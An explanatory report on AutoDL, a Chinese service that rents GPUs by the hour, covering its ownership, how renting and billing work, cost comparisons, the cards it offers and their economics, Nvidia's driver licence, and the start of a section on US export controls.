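# AutoDL: hourly GPU rental in China

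## What is AutoDL, who runs it and who uses it?

AutoDL is a Chinese website that rents out graphics processors by the hour, mostly to people doing machine learning. Its full Chinese name, AutoDL算力云, means roughly "AutoDL compute cloud", and the company that runs it is Seetacloud (视拓云). A customer registers, puts some money into an account and picks a processor, then works on a machine in a Chinese data centre through a notebook in the browser or from a remote terminal. The cost is typically a few yuan an hour. (AutoDL was also the name of a machine-learning competition in 2019 and 2020, which has nothing to do with the rental site.)

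### The hardware and the rented machine

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the chips now also do most of the arithmetic in AI, because training or running a neural network is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Programs that need a GPU can be very slow without one. A Chinese programmer tried a robot-mapping program on an ordinary processor, where it completed about one step every two seconds, before eventually renting from AutoDL.

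The memory on a GPU card limits how large a model the card can hold. At the common precision of 16 bits, each of a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up two bytes. *每日分享18* ("Daily share 18"), a set of AutoDL tips, uses Meta's Llama 3 8B as an example download. That model has about eight billion parameters, so it needs about 16 gigabytes just to load. An Nvidia RTX 4090, with 24 gigabytes, can hold it. Training every parameter takes far more memory, because the card must also store a correction for each parameter and the running averages that the training method uses. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 128 gigabytes for this model, which is far more than any gaming card has.

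The 3090, 4090 and 5090 are consumer cards, which Nvidia sells for gaming PCs. Data-centre cards such as the A100, A800 and H20 go into servers and usually have more memory, up to 80 gigabytes on an A100. They also usually have faster links between cards, which matter when a model has to be split across several of them. One consumer card is often enough for a student to train an image classifier or adapt a small language model.

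Customers rent GPUs as part of an instance, a software environment they can start and stop, with one or more GPUs attached. On AutoDL, an instance is a container, which has its own files and programs but shares the core of the host machine's operating system with other customers' containers. Each instance starts from an image, a saved copy of an operating system with its software. A short user guide, *一、AutoDL租用服务器* ("Renting a server on AutoDL"), lists the steps in order: choosing a server in the "compute market", choosing an image, uploading files to the site's storage and opening a terminal.

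### Seetacloud and SeetaTech

Public information on Seetacloud is scarce. Its shareholders, any outside funding and AutoDL's exact launch date all remain unclear.

Seetacloud may be connected to SeetaTech (中科视拓), a Beijing computer-vision company. The best clue is that both Chinese names contain the characters 视拓. According to a profile in IT World Canada, apparently written by SeetaTech itself, the company's core members came from a vision research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. Its chairman and chief technology officer, Shan Shiguang, had worked on computer vision, especially face recognition, for about 20 years.

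A designer's portfolio page, *Streamline AI Deployment with Graphical UI Components*, describes work with SeetaTech in 2018 and 2019 on "AutoDL 算力云" and a second platform called SeeTaaS. SeeTaaS was for businesses, whose staff mostly wanted to upload data, label it, pick a model and train it in bulk without programming. One example is predicting the health of cows from their body shape. AutoDL was for individual developers. The design team found that these users spent most of their effort adapting and testing models, and had trouble reproducing other people's models from scratch. The first AutoDL prototype therefore gave them templates that fixed the algorithm, settings and dataset, and an online platform for sharing their best experiments.

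AutoDL seems to have begun as training software, with GPU rental either built around it or added later. This comes from one designer's account of the design stage, and the designer may have written the "compute cloud" label afterwards. The account makes it likely that AutoDL originated at SeetaTech, but Seetacloud could be a subsidiary, a spin-off or a separate firm that took the product over.

The launch date is also uncertain. The rental service was probably running by September 2022, since two screenshots on AutoDL's help page *学术资源加速* ("Academic resource acceleration") have date stamps from that month in their filenames.

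### The link to GPUhub

GPUhub is an English-language GPU rental service with prices in dollars. *GPUhub Computing Power Cloud* (2025), a listing on Product Hunt, where makers announce new products, gives the launch date as 10 November 2025.

GPUhub's technical documentation contains many leftovers from AutoDL. The first code example in the guide to GPUhub's API, which lets customers' own programs start and stop containers, sends its request to AutoDL's server. Inside a GPUhub container, the variable that holds the container's identifier is named AutoDLContainerUUID. One example has the Chinese for "your token" where the others have English. GPUhub also offers elastic deployment, which automatically starts and stops many containers on whatever suitable GPUs are free. It officially released this service to businesses only on 6 January 2026, but several of the sample responses for it carry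 dates from 2022.

GPUhub probably runs on AutoDL's software, or a close copy of it, and its documentation is probably an incomplete translation of AutoDL's. Its ownership is less clear. GPUhub's policy against cryptocurrency mining names the operator as GPUhub PTE. LTD., a form of company name used in Singapore (GPUhub, 2025). The same name heads the agreement that lets customers make a program on their instance reachable from the internet (GPUhub, 2025). Neither document mentions Seetacloud.

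Parts of the second agreement seem to have been written for China. Users must pass real-name authentication and may not set up or rent private lines, including VPNs, for cross-border business. But shared contract language, like shared code, doesn't show who owns the services. The same people may own both, or GPUhub may only license the software.

### Who uses it

AutoDL does not appear to publish a user count. A Chinese blogger who compared rental platforms in 2024 wrote that AutoDL had the most users of any paid service, had formerly offered the best prices, and was sometimes impossible to rent from. The rest of the post focused on a competitor, Luchen Cloud, so the blogger had no obvious reason to flatter AutoDL, but gave no figures to support this impression.

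Involution Hell's *Compute Platforms* (2026), a handbook by a community of developers, gives better evidence of what kind of people rent from AutoDL. It recommends the service to individual developers, beginners, students and teams on a tight budget, especially for short projects. By contrast, it describes Alibaba Cloud as "enterprise-grade". The handbook also explains how to connect PyCharm, a popular Python editor, to an AutoDL instance, so that users can write code on a laptop and run it on the rented GPU. For students and researchers, it also suggests InternStudio, a free alternative from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

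*环境配置指南* ("Environment setup guide"), written for beginners with large language models, is more telling because it makes no recommendations. It covers basic setup, explaining how to speed up downloads from pip and conda, the standard tools for installing Python software, and how to configure ports on AutoDL. Its writers evidently expect many readers to be using AutoDL's machines.

Some customers are closer to hobbyists. *06. Use Cloud GPU* explains how to run ComfyUI, a tool for generating images through visual workflows, on an AutoDL instance and then open it to the public internet. For the rental step, it refers readers to tutorials on the video site Bilibili, so there was already enough teaching material that the author saw no need to write more.

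GPUhub says in its anti-mining policy that it mainly serves education and scientific research, and it offers preferential terms to college students who verify their status. A company has good reason to stress its academic side in such a policy, and GPUhub's customers may differ from AutoDL's.

All this evidence is skewed towards beginners, because they are the ones who need guides. A business running hundreds of containers through the API would leave hardly any public trace. The guides therefore show that students and individual developers are among AutoDL's customers, but not what share they make up.

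### Ready-made images

Much of AutoDL's appeal to beginners is that its machines can start from an image with compatible software already installed. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two best-known frameworks for building neural networks, work only with certain versions of Python and of CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on its GPUs. The CUDA version must also be compatible with the card.

AutoDL lists such images in the documentation for its private-cloud software. One pairs TensorFlow 2.9.0 with Python 3.8 and CUDA 11.2. Another has the much older TensorFlow 1.15.5, for code that hasn't been updated. A third has PyTorch for Huawei's Ascend chips, which use Huawei's own software layer, CANN, instead of CUDA. Customers can also add their own images if they adapt the remote login. An instance will still start without JupyterLab, but it won't have the browser notebook.

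The public site also has community images, which come with the environments for projects on Git, which most programmers use to share code. A student who wants to rerun a published model can start from a machine where someone else has already set up the software. SeetaTech's designers meant their templates to solve a similar problem.

The images have limits. The programmer with the robot-mapping project needed an old version of PyTorch, but AutoDL did not offer the old images with a 4090 because that card cannot use such early versions of CUDA. The programmer instead rented an RTX 2080 Ti, a card from 2018, with PyTorch 1.5.1 and CUDA 10.1. The image's copy of PyTorch would not link with the rest of the program, and the programmer had to use a different build from PyTorch's own site. The instance also had no graphical desktop, so the programmer had to install remote-desktop software to see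 the program's window.

### The academic proxy

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and Hugging Face, the main site for open AI models, can be slow to reach from inside China. AutoDL runs a proxy for them, which is a server that fetches pages on the user's behalf. One terminal command loads a script called network_turbo, which sets the environment variables that route most programs' web traffic through the proxy. Notebook users can do the same with a few lines of Python.

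The proxy covers three GitHub domains and Hugging Face's main domain. AutoDL restricts it to academic use, does not promise stability, and reserves the right to switch it off if it is attacked. The company advises users to turn the proxy off when they finish, since it can interfere with normal connections, and suggests public mirrors as an alternative.

Users' experience of it varies. The robot-mapping programmer got only a "503" error, meaning the service was unavailable. *每日分享18* gives the command for the proxy but calls it unnecessary, favouring a private proxy run on the rented machine. It also replaces the Chinese mirrors for software packages (Alibaba's, Tsinghua University's and Huawei's) with the original foreign sources.

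For large models, though, even this user recommends downloading from ModelScope, Alibaba's domestic counterpart to Hugging Face, because downloads through a proxy become very slow near the end. If that experience is typical, AutoDL's proxy is most useful for code and other small files, and less useful for the multi-gigabyte model files that many customers rent a GPU to run.

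## How does renting work, and what does it cost?

An AutoDL customer picks a GPU, a region and an image, uploads data, and starts the instance. When finished, the customer shuts it down and eventually releases it, giving up the machine and the files on its disks. Users have described the early steps in some detail. The most detailed billing rules come from GPUhub, a dollar-priced service that probably runs on AutoDL's software. AutoDL's rules are probably similar, but its rates, free allowances and deadlines may differ.

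### Choosing a card and starting work

The choice of card often depends on memory. 慕雪, in *【AI】智谱AutoGLM部署教程* ("Deploying Zhipu's AutoGLM"), used AutoDL to run a model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in December 2025 to operate a phone's apps. Its developers said it could just about run in 24 gigabytes. In practice it used about 27, including some memory shared with the rest of the machine, so 慕雪 recommends a card with 32 or 48 gigabytes. The host machine also had to support CUDA 12.8 or later, to match an image with PyTorch 2.8.0 and Python 3.12.

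Once the instance is running, the user can connect through SSH (an encrypted remote terminal) or JupyterLab in the browser. 慕雪 points out that JupyterLab's terminal keeps running by itself, so a long job doesn't need a separate tool to keep it running.

Region matters mostly because of storage. The guide *一、AutoDL租用服务器* tells users to select a region before uploading. On GPUhub, instances can share stored files only within one region, so a customer may have to copy a dataset to another region if the only free card is there. GPUhub suggests keeping code and important data in this shared storage, which is safer but slower than the instance's own disk, and copying training data to that disk. It also provides a read-only folder of common datasets and models, so users may not have to upload their own copies.

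### What the customer pays for

Under pay-as-you-go, renters pay the hourly rate for as long as the instance is switched on, whether or not the GPU is in use. According to GPUhub's *GPU Container Instances*, the service measures time to the second, takes payment every hour and again at shutdown, and charges at least one cent. If a training run finishes at midnight and the renter switches the instance off at 9 a.m., the renter pays for nine idle hours.

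The usual remedy is to have the machine shut itself down. GPUhub suggests adding a shutdown command after the training command. If a semicolon joins the two, the machine shuts down even if the training program crashes. A double ampersand (&&) shuts it down only if training succeeds, so a crash in the first minute could leave the user paying for the instance all night. The semicolon avoids that charge, but the user has to save the program's log to a file, because anything printed on the screen disappears at shutdown.

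A second way to save money is to start the instance without its GPU. GPUhub's no-GPU mode provides half a processor core and 2 gigabytes of memory for $0.10 an hour, with the same files in place. That is enough to edit code, move data or fix a broken installation. AutoDL has this mode too, and *每日分享18* recommends it for writing and debugging code. For bugs that appear only on the GPU, GPUhub suggests testing on one card and adding more only for the full training run.

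### Why a stopped instance can lose its GPU

When a pay-as-you-go customer shuts down an instance, GPUhub keeps the files and stops charging for the GPU, which another customer can then rent immediately. The files are usually on a disk inside the host machine, so the instance needs a free GPU on that same machine to restart. If there isn't one, the customer has to wait, even if identical GPUs are available elsewhere in the data centre.

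On GPUhub, the customer can get around this by starting in no-GPU mode to retrieve files, moving the instance to another host, or saving its system as an image and starting a new instance from it. The image does not include the data disk, so a dataset or half-trained model stored there must be transferred separately. No-GPU mode also frees the GPU for other people, so it carries the same risk as a shutdown.

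This is probably what the blogger yangxlai ran into in 2024, when AutoDL sometimes had nothing to rent. Like AutoDL and GPUhub, the Chinese company DaoCloud doesn't reserve the card after shutdown on d.run, its GPU container rental service. It also releases any instance that has stayed off for 15 days. In early 2025 d.run didn't save the system disk at shutdown, so users had to back up their work first. AutoDL may have a time limit of its own, so it's risky to keep the only copy of important work on an instance that is switched off.

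### Prepaid terms and refunds

GPUhub customers who need a guaranteed GPU can prepay for a day, week or month. Prepaying costs less per hour than pay-as-you-go if the machine runs all the time, and the GPU stays reserved even while the instance is off. When the term ends, the instance shuts down but its data remains, and the customer can renew or switch to pay-as-you-go.

Customers can also switch before the term ends and get some of their money back. GPUhub recalculates the bill using the rate for the time they used. For example, someone who pays for a month and leaves after eight days pays at the weekly rate, because they passed seven days. GPUhub deducts this sum from any vouchers first and then from the money paid, and does not refund leftover vouchers.

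GPUhub recommends subscribing and then switching as the most economical approach. This removes most of the risk of buying too long a term for someone who wants a machine running continuously but can't predict for how long. Renters still have to pay the full sum upfront, and they benefit little if the machine would be off most of the time.

Businesses that use elastic deployment can prepay in a different way, by buying a package of hours on one model of card. If a business buys a one-day package for the RTX 5090 and a container runs on a 5090 for an hour, 23 hours remain. If the system places the next container on a 4090, the business pays the normal hourly rate. A package saves money only if enough of the work runs on the card it covers.

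### Storage charges

Each GPUhub instance comes with a free data disk of 50 to 100 gigabytes, in a folder still called autodl-tmp. Most of these are fast local disks with no second copy, and GPUhub does not guarantee that they will last. The shared file storage keeps several copies of the data, which remain after an instance is released. The first 20 gigabytes are free, and the default limit is 200 gigabytes per user. Saved images have a separate free allowance of 30 gigabytes.

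Beyond these allowances, GPUhub charges $0.002 per gigabyte per day for all three. For file storage and images, it charges for the largest amount held at any point in the day. A user with 50 gigabytes of files pays for 30 of them, or $0.06 a day. (GPUhub's own example gives $0.60, which looks like a slip in the arithmetic.)

A pay-as-you-go customer who enlarges their data disk pays for the extra space every midnight, even when the instance is shut down, until they shrink the disk or release the instance. An extra 100 gigabytes costs $0.20 a day, or about $6 a month. If the account runs out of money, GPUhub keeps the data for a while as the debt grows, but it may delete files once the debt passes $10.

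### What a 40-hour job costs

Suppose a student fine-tunes a model (trains an existing one further on new data) for 40 hours on one RTX 4090, spread over a week. The student also spends ten hours fixing code without a GPU and keeps 50 gigabytes in file storage. Few AutoDL prices can be found with a date attached, so this example assumes 3 yuan an hour for the card and a 10% discount for renting by the week, neither of which is an AutoDL quote. The storage and no-GPU charges are GPUhub's, converted at about 7 yuan to the dollar.

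| Cost in yuan | Pay-as-you-go | Weekly term |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 120 | 454 |
| Ten hours without a GPU | 7 | 0 |
| 50 GB of file storage for seven days | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **130** | **457** |

Pay-as-you-go is much cheaper for the student, almost regardless of the assumed card price. The student needs the GPU for 40 of the week's 168 hours, so a weekly rental would have to be about 76% cheaper per hour to break even on the card. With a 10% discount, it pays off only if the student uses the GPU for more than about 151 hours a week. However, pay-as-you-go doesn't guarantee that the student will get the card back each morning, and that guarantee might be worth the extra money just before a deadline.

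Carelessness costs more than storage does. Leaving the instance on for two ten-hour nights would add 60 yuan, or nearly half the original bill.

Forty hours is enough for many training runs with a small model. For *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) used rented RTX 4090s to train 400-million-parameter models to recognise unsafe prompts. One batch of 30 training runs took 7.14 GPU-hours, or about 14 minutes per run. But the whole project used 109 GPU-hours, and the main experiment took only 45 of them. The rest included pilots, follow-up experiments, setup and downloads. A student who budgets only for the final training run will probably run out of money.

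### How other prices compare

Alderete and colleagues paid $88.60 in total, or about $0.81 per GPU-hour. At 7 yuan to the dollar, that is 5.7 yuan, nearly twice the price assumed for the student. They don't name the provider.

HPC-AI, another rental service, has lower rates. Its *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists the RTX 4090 from $0.48 per card an hour and the RTX 5090 from $0.62. But HPC-AI rents only whole machines with eight cards, so the smallest 4090 rental costs $3.84 an hour, or about 27 yuan. This suits a company with a large job much better than a student who needs one card.

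CTyun, China Telecom's cloud, has a similar catch. It sells researchers a package of 730 hours on an A100, with processor time and memory, for 2,691 yuan. That is 3.69 yuan an hour, which seems very cheap for a data-centre card. But the package is non-refundable and lasts one month, so a researcher would have to run the card non-stop to get that rate. Someone who used only 40 hours would pay about 67 yuan an hour. CTyun lists the much weaker A10 at the same price, so the A100 figure may be a mistake.

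University clusters are probably AutoDL's toughest competition for those who can use them. The Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology has charged between 2.40 and 6 yuan per card-hour since September 2025, depending on whether a job has low, medium or high priority in the queue, according to its *Resource Pricing (HPC Phase III)*. The university identifies the card only as "ACD", but users can rent a fraction of it through MIG, an Nvidia feature for dividing one GPU into several. The RTX 4090 doesn't have MIG, so this is probably a data-centre card.

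A whole server costs 720 yuan a day, the same as renting eight cards for 24 hours at the medium rate of 3.75 yuan an hour, so there seems to be no discount for taking the full machine. At the low rate, the student's 40 hours would cost 96 yuan. Storage would be free, because each user gets a terabyte at no charge. A second terabyte costs half a yuan a day, compared with about 14 yuan at GPUhub's rate.

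| Provider | Card | Yuan per GPU-hour | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKUST(GZ), from September 2025 | "ACD" | 2.40 to 6.00 | Price depends on priority in the queue |
| CTyun, undated | A100 | 3.69 | Only if the customer uses all 730 hours in a month |
| *GPU Cloud Pricing*, 2026 | RTX 4090 | from about 3.4 | Eight cards at a time |
| *GPU Cloud Pricing*, 2026 | RTX 5090 | from about 4.3 | Eight cards at a time |
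| Alderete and colleagues, 2026 | RTX 4090 | about 5.7 | Average over the project, including setup |

Renters with short jobs may want to check the conditions before the price. The lowest commercial rates go to people who can use eight cards or a whole month, and the university's lowest rate goes to people who can wait. AutoDL's advantage for individuals is that they can rent one card for an afternoon. It is unclear how much extra, if anything, they pay for that, but yangxlai's remark that AutoDL's prices used to be the best suggests that at least one rival had undercut it by 2024.

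### The price rises of 2026

Computing became more expensive in China during 2026. In September, *Economic Daily* (2026) reported in *算力涨价，还会涨多久？* ("How long will compute prices keep rising?") that Tencent Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu's AI cloud had all raised prices since the start of the year, by more than 30% for some services.

Experts quoted by the newspaper mostly blame demand outgrowing supply. By March, AI models in China were processing more than 140 trillion tokens (the chunks of text they read and write) a day, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025. Advanced chips and fast memory were scarce, and new data centres take a long time to build and connect to power. One of the experts, Li Mingyan of the Saizhi research institute, also thinks cloud companies have stopped subsidising growth and started seeking profits.

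The shortage extended beyond China. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price of renting an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

It is unclear whether AutoDL also raised its prices. *Economic Daily* doesn't mention AutoDL, and a rise at Alibaba Cloud doesn't prove that a site renting out many gaming cards raised its prices too. Still, there is reason to expect some increase, because the newspaper puts computing at 70 to 80% of a rental company's operating costs, so a 30% rise in that cost would raise total operating costs by 21 to 24%. Customers priced out of the large clouds might also move to cheaper sites and compete for the same cards. But a rental company that bought its cards before the rise could hold its prices for a while.

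A 30% increase would add 36 yuan to the student's 120-yuan GPU bill. A small company renting eight 4090s around the clock at the same assumed price would pay about 5,200 yuan more a month. The experts in *Economic Daily* expect prices to stay level or rise somewhat before they settle over the next two or three years. They expect high-end training to stay expensive the longest.

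## Which GPUs does AutoDL offer, and where do they come from?

AutoDL seems to rent mostly Nvidia gaming cards, along with some workstation and data-centre cards and a few Chinese chips. It is unclear who owns them. The newest detailed list comes from GPUhub, and AutoDL's mainland site may not offer every card on that list.

### The cards

| Type | Cards, with memory in gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Consumer | GTX 1080 Ti (11), Titan Xp (12), RTX 2080 Ti (11), 3060 (12), 3080 Ti (12), 3090 (24), 4090 (24), 4090D (24), 5090 (32) |
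| Workstation | RTX A4000 (16), RTX A5000 (24), RTX Pro 6000 (96) |
| Data-centre | P40 (24), V100 (16 or 32), A40 (48), L20 (48), A100 (40 or 80), H20 (96) |
| Chinese accelerators | Cambricon MLU 200 series, Huawei Ascend series |

Workstation cards are models that Nvidia sells to engineers and designers for desktop computers. The 4090D is a slightly weaker 4090 for the Chinese market.

Parts of the list are old. GPUhub describes the A100 and the 4090 as the top cards of the "new generation", but Nvidia launched them in 2020 and 2022. The H20, L20 and 4090D appear only in a table of the processors that accompany each card, and the 5090 and Pro 6000 appear only in the API guide. The list is therefore a better guide to what the platform has offered over the years than to what a customer could rent today. At least some of the list applies to AutoDL itself, which has rented out the 2080 Ti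 and the 4090.

GPUhub still recommends some old cards. It suggests the P40, from 2016, for programs that need a lot of memory but can't run on CUDA 11 or later, and the Titan Xp for beginners. But at 16-bit precision the Titan Xp manages only about 12 trillion operations a second, compared with about 71 trillion for the 3090, 165 trillion for the 4090 and 312 trillion for the A100.

The Chinese chips are harder to use. The Cambricon cards can't train models, and customers must convert a model's numbers to 8-bit integers before running it on them. Huawei's Ascend cards can both train and run models, but GPUhub tells customers to install MindSpore, Huawei's framework. That advice may be out of date, since AutoDL has a PyTorch image for Ascend.

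### How many cards AutoDL has

The best clue to AutoDL's size is an example in its *弹性部署API文档* ("Elastic deployment API documentation"), part of the manual for its private-cloud software. A customer's program can request the number of GPUs in stock, and the sample reply gives stock figures for three GPU models.

| Card | Total | Idle | Share idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 2,285 | 215 | 9.4% |
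| RTX 3080 Ti | 392 | 20 | 5.1% |
| RTX A4000 | 24 | 6 | 25% |

This is a documentation example, and nobody has audited it. AutoDL's developers may have copied real figures from the public site, since few private customers would own 2,285 4090s, or made them up. The example is undated, but other samples on the page are dated 2022 and early 2023, and the page's table of CUDA versions stops at 12.2, which Nvidia released in mid-2023. Even if the numbers were once real, they could be about three years old.

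The equivalent example in GPUhub's API guide raises more doubt. It lists 2,850 RTX 5090s (312 idle) and 640 RTX Pro 6000s (48 idle) in a single region that appears to be Singapore, which would be a huge stock for such a new service.

If AutoDL's figures were real, about nine in ten of its 4090s were in use. That would still fit the shortages yangxlai mentioned, because spare cards can't always be used together. GPUhub warns that its stock count assumes one GPU per container. The idle cards may be in different machines, so a request for a container with two GPUs can fail even when the count is well above two.

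### Who owns the machines

Seetacloud might own the machines, lease them from data centres, list other people's cards, or do all three. No public record seems to show which.

GPUhub pairs the 4090 with at least five different server processors, some from Intel and some from AMD. This weakly suggests that the machines were not all bought at once, since a company that did that would probably have fewer kinds of processor. They could belong to one owner who bought in batches over several years, or to several owners.

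A platform can grow quickly by pooling other companies' machines. It installs its software on spare servers in many data centres, hides the differences between them from customers, and sends each job to a suitable card that is free. The platform avoids paying for the hardware upfront, but depends on its partners to keep the machines running. HPC-AI openly rents out other owners' servers this way. It stress-tests the servers for two days first, then shares the revenue with the owner and reports to them monthly or quarterly.

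Vast.ai is a full marketplace, with many sellers competing for customers. According to its *GPU Pricing* page, supply and demand set the prices, not the company.

AutoDL calls its list of machines a "compute market", and its API lets customers filter by price. These facts don't show that independent owners set the prices, since a single seller could also charge different rates for different machines. "Rental platform" is the safer description unless evidence of outside sellers turns up.

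### The private cloud

AutoDL also offers its software as a private cloud for organisations that want the same kind of service for their own staff or students. The customer presumably supplies the machines, as is usual with private clouds. A university department with 40 GPUs, for example, could use the software to share them without giving everyone a login to every server.

Each organisation is a "tenant" with its own administrators, who decide which images its users can start from. Users can request a single container, a "ReplicaSet" or a "Job". A ReplicaSet keeps a chosen number of copies running, which suits a service that must always be available. A Job runs a fixed number of containers, a few at a time, which suits a batch of experiments. The system finds a suitable machine for each container, and users can block a faulty machine for 24 hours.

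AutoDL seems to run at least part of the control system for its private cloud, even if the GPUs are in the customer's building. In its examples, requests go to a server at AutoDL's own web address, and remote logins pass through another AutoDL address. An organisation with sensitive data would want to check this first.

### Why consumer cards suit this business

Consumer cards have slow links to other cards, but this doesn't matter to customers who need only one. As long as the model fits in the card's memory, they mainly need the most computing power for their money.

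The larger clouds choose their GPUs differently. CTyun, for example, lists the L20, A100, A10 and V100 for AI computing, which are all data-centre cards.

In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) make the case for consumer cards in a much more demanding setting, training a two-billion-parameter language model from scratch on RTX 5090s. They used 24 cards for the first ten days and 96 for the next seven, a total of 22,514 GPU-hours. They put the cost at $6,900. On 15 tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge, the model beat Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B overall and came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B.

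The team had its own cluster and received computing resources from Yanfu Investments, an investment firm. It did not use AutoDL, so the project is evidence of what the cards can do but is little guide to what an AutoDL customer could do or would pay.

The $6,900 figure is based on about $0.31 per GPU-hour, or about 12,000 yuan a month for an eight-card server. That rate is the team's own hardware and electricity cost spread over five years. But for the other cards in the comparison, the team used prices from a public rental site, which also cover idle time and profit. The $6,900 also leaves out failed runs, smaller experiments, data preparation and staff.

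The next table adds two public rental prices for the 5090, from HPC-AI's *NVIDIA RTX 5090 ALIVE ON CLOUD* and Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPUs from $1.39/hr*. The last column shows how many quintillion (billion billion) 16-bit operations a dollar buys at the card's top speed.

| Card and price | Memory | Link between cards | Dollars per hour | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, rented | 80 GB | 600 GB/s | 1.79 | 0.63 |
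| H200, rented | 141 GB | 900 GB/s | 4.00 | 0.89 |
| RTX Pro 6000, rented | 96 GB | 128 GB/s | 1.89 | 0.96 |
| RTX 5090, team's own cost | 32 GB | 128 GB/s | 0.31 | 2.43 |
| RTX 5090, HPC-AI | 32 GB | 128 GB/s | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| RTX 5090, Runpod's dearer tier | 32 GB | 128 GB/s | 1.39 | 0.54 |

Consumer cards such as the 5090 can be a bargain, depending on the rent. On the team's figures, the 5090 does 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H200. At HPC-AI's price the advantage shrinks to about 1.4 times, and at Runpod's higher price the 5090 is worse value than the A100. Runpod also has a cheaper tier at $0.69. The training run would cost about $14,000 at HPC-AI's rate and $31,000 at Runpod's higher one.

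### Where consumer cards fall short

Memory is the first limit. At the rule-of-thumb 16 bytes per parameter, training even a two-billion-parameter model takes about 32 gigabytes, which would fill a 5090's memory before any text was processed. Luo and colleagues had to divide the model's layers and the training method's running averages among several cards.

The cards then have to exchange data. Data-centre cards such as the A100 can use NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection, but the 5090 doesn't have it and must use the ordinary slots on the server's circuit board. Nvidia's driver also stops consumer cards from sending data straight to each other, so the data goes through the server's main memory.

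Luo and colleagues got around this with a modified driver, which let eight cards combine their results at about 27 gigabytes a second, up from about 15. At two bytes per parameter, the corrections that the cards must share after each training step total about 4 gigabytes for this model. Sharing them among eight cards would take roughly half a second with the standard driver and a quarter of a second with the modified one.

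Half a second is tolerable if it doesn't happen often. Each of the team's training steps covered 6.3 million tokens and took about 13 seconds on 24 cards. On 96 cards a step took about 4 seconds, so the cards spent a larger share of their time exchanging data. Each card's speed fell by 19%, from 238 to 192 trillion operations a second.

An AutoDL customer would find this harder to copy. Containers use the host machine's driver, so the customer can't install a modified one without the platform's help. The same training would also take more than three months on a single eight-card machine. These limits don't matter much to someone adapting a small model on one card.

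### Nvidia's licence

Nvidia sells its cards outright but only licenses the driver, the software that lets a computer use them. In late 2017 it changed the licence for its GeForce driver, which runs its gaming cards, to forbid use in data centres except for blockchain processing. A company that fills a server hall with 4090s and rents them out for AI seems to be doing what the licence forbids.

Restrictions of some kind were still in place in 2026. Luo and colleagues say Nvidia's licence prevents them from publishing details of one of their driver changes, and they also blame it for a lack of public places to rent a 5090.

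The second claim is too strong, because Runpod and HPC-AI both advertise 5090s openly. There is also no clear sign that Nvidia has acted against AutoDL or its Chinese competitors. The clause may still discourage large clouds that need a good relationship with Nvidia, leaving consumer cards to smaller companies. That would help explain CTyun's choice of cards, but so would the demands of business customers.

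### What card owners earn

Whoever owns AutoDL's cards bears the risk that the cards lose value. TMTPost's *一张显卡两周跌4000块，算力租赁的“房东”们被套住了* ("A graphics card falls 4,000 yuan in two weeks, trapping the 'landlords' of compute rental"), published in December 2026, describes how this risk affected GPU owners that year, though it doesn't cover AutoDL. The owners it describes include small investors who buy a few dozen 4090s or 5090s, often from dealers in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market, and pay someone else to house them and rent them out. These investors generally can't get cards like the H100, because large clouds and computing centres have priority.

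The price of a 4090 with a blower fan, a design that suits servers, fell from a peak of 27,000 yuan in June to 14,000. The equivalent 5090 fell from about 35,000 to 29,000, but not steadily. In October, rumours that Nvidia was stopping production helped push the 5090 from about 30,000 yuan to more than 50,000 in two weeks, before buyers backed away.

TMTPost puts the rent for a 4090 at 2 to 4 yuan an hour, and the owner's net income at 570 to 2,000 yuan a month if the card is never idle. The rent for a 30-day month would be 1,440 to 2,880 yuan, so electricity and hosting must cost about 875 yuan. The table uses that cost and a rent of 3 yuan an hour to estimate how long an owner would take to earn back the price of the card.

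| Share of hours rented | Net income per month | Payback if bought at 14,000 yuan | Payback if bought at 27,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,285 yuan | 11 months | 21 months |
| 75% | 745 yuan | 19 months | 36 months |
| 50% | 205 yuan | 68 months | 132 months |

The bottom row is somewhat too pessimistic, because an idle card uses less electricity. Even so, occupancy matters more than the purchase price. An owner who paid the June peak price but kept the card rented would recover the money much sooner than one who paid half as much and rented it out only half the time.

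TMTPost estimates that a card that is always rented takes two to four years to pay for itself, and many people in the trade expect at least four in practice. These periods are longer than most of the table's results for full occupancy, perhaps because the table leaves out the rest of the server and any commission to a platform. One operator of a small data centre in Ningxia brings in about 100,000 yuan a month when every machine is rented, but spends 110,000 on hardware, electricity and maintenance.

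A card can lose more in resale value than it earns in rent. Someone who bought a 4090 at the June peak had lost 13,000 yuan on the card by December, while six months of rent at the top of TMTPost's range would have brought in 12,000. The owner of a 5090 did better, losing about 6,000 yuan on the card and earning between 7,800 and 14,400 in rent.

Companies earn the steadiest profits when they have a reliable supply of high-end cards and customers who sign for three to five years. Litong Electronics (利通电子), which has both, had a gross margin of about 39% on computing rental in 2025. AutoDL's pay-as-you-go customers can leave after an hour, so the owners of its cards need a steady flow of new renters.

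## What do US export controls mean for AutoDL and its users?

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules apply mainly to whoever ships or sells the chips, so they affect a student renting a card on AutoDL mostly through which cards are available and how much they cost. They matter more to the cards' owners, whose legal position depends on the model of card and when it entered China.

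The Commerce Department writes the rules and applies them to Nvidia's chips because the chips depend on US technology, even though a Taiwanese company makes them. The rules still apply after a card changes owners.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main metric in the controls is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If a chip runs at different speeds for different bit lengths, the highest result counts.

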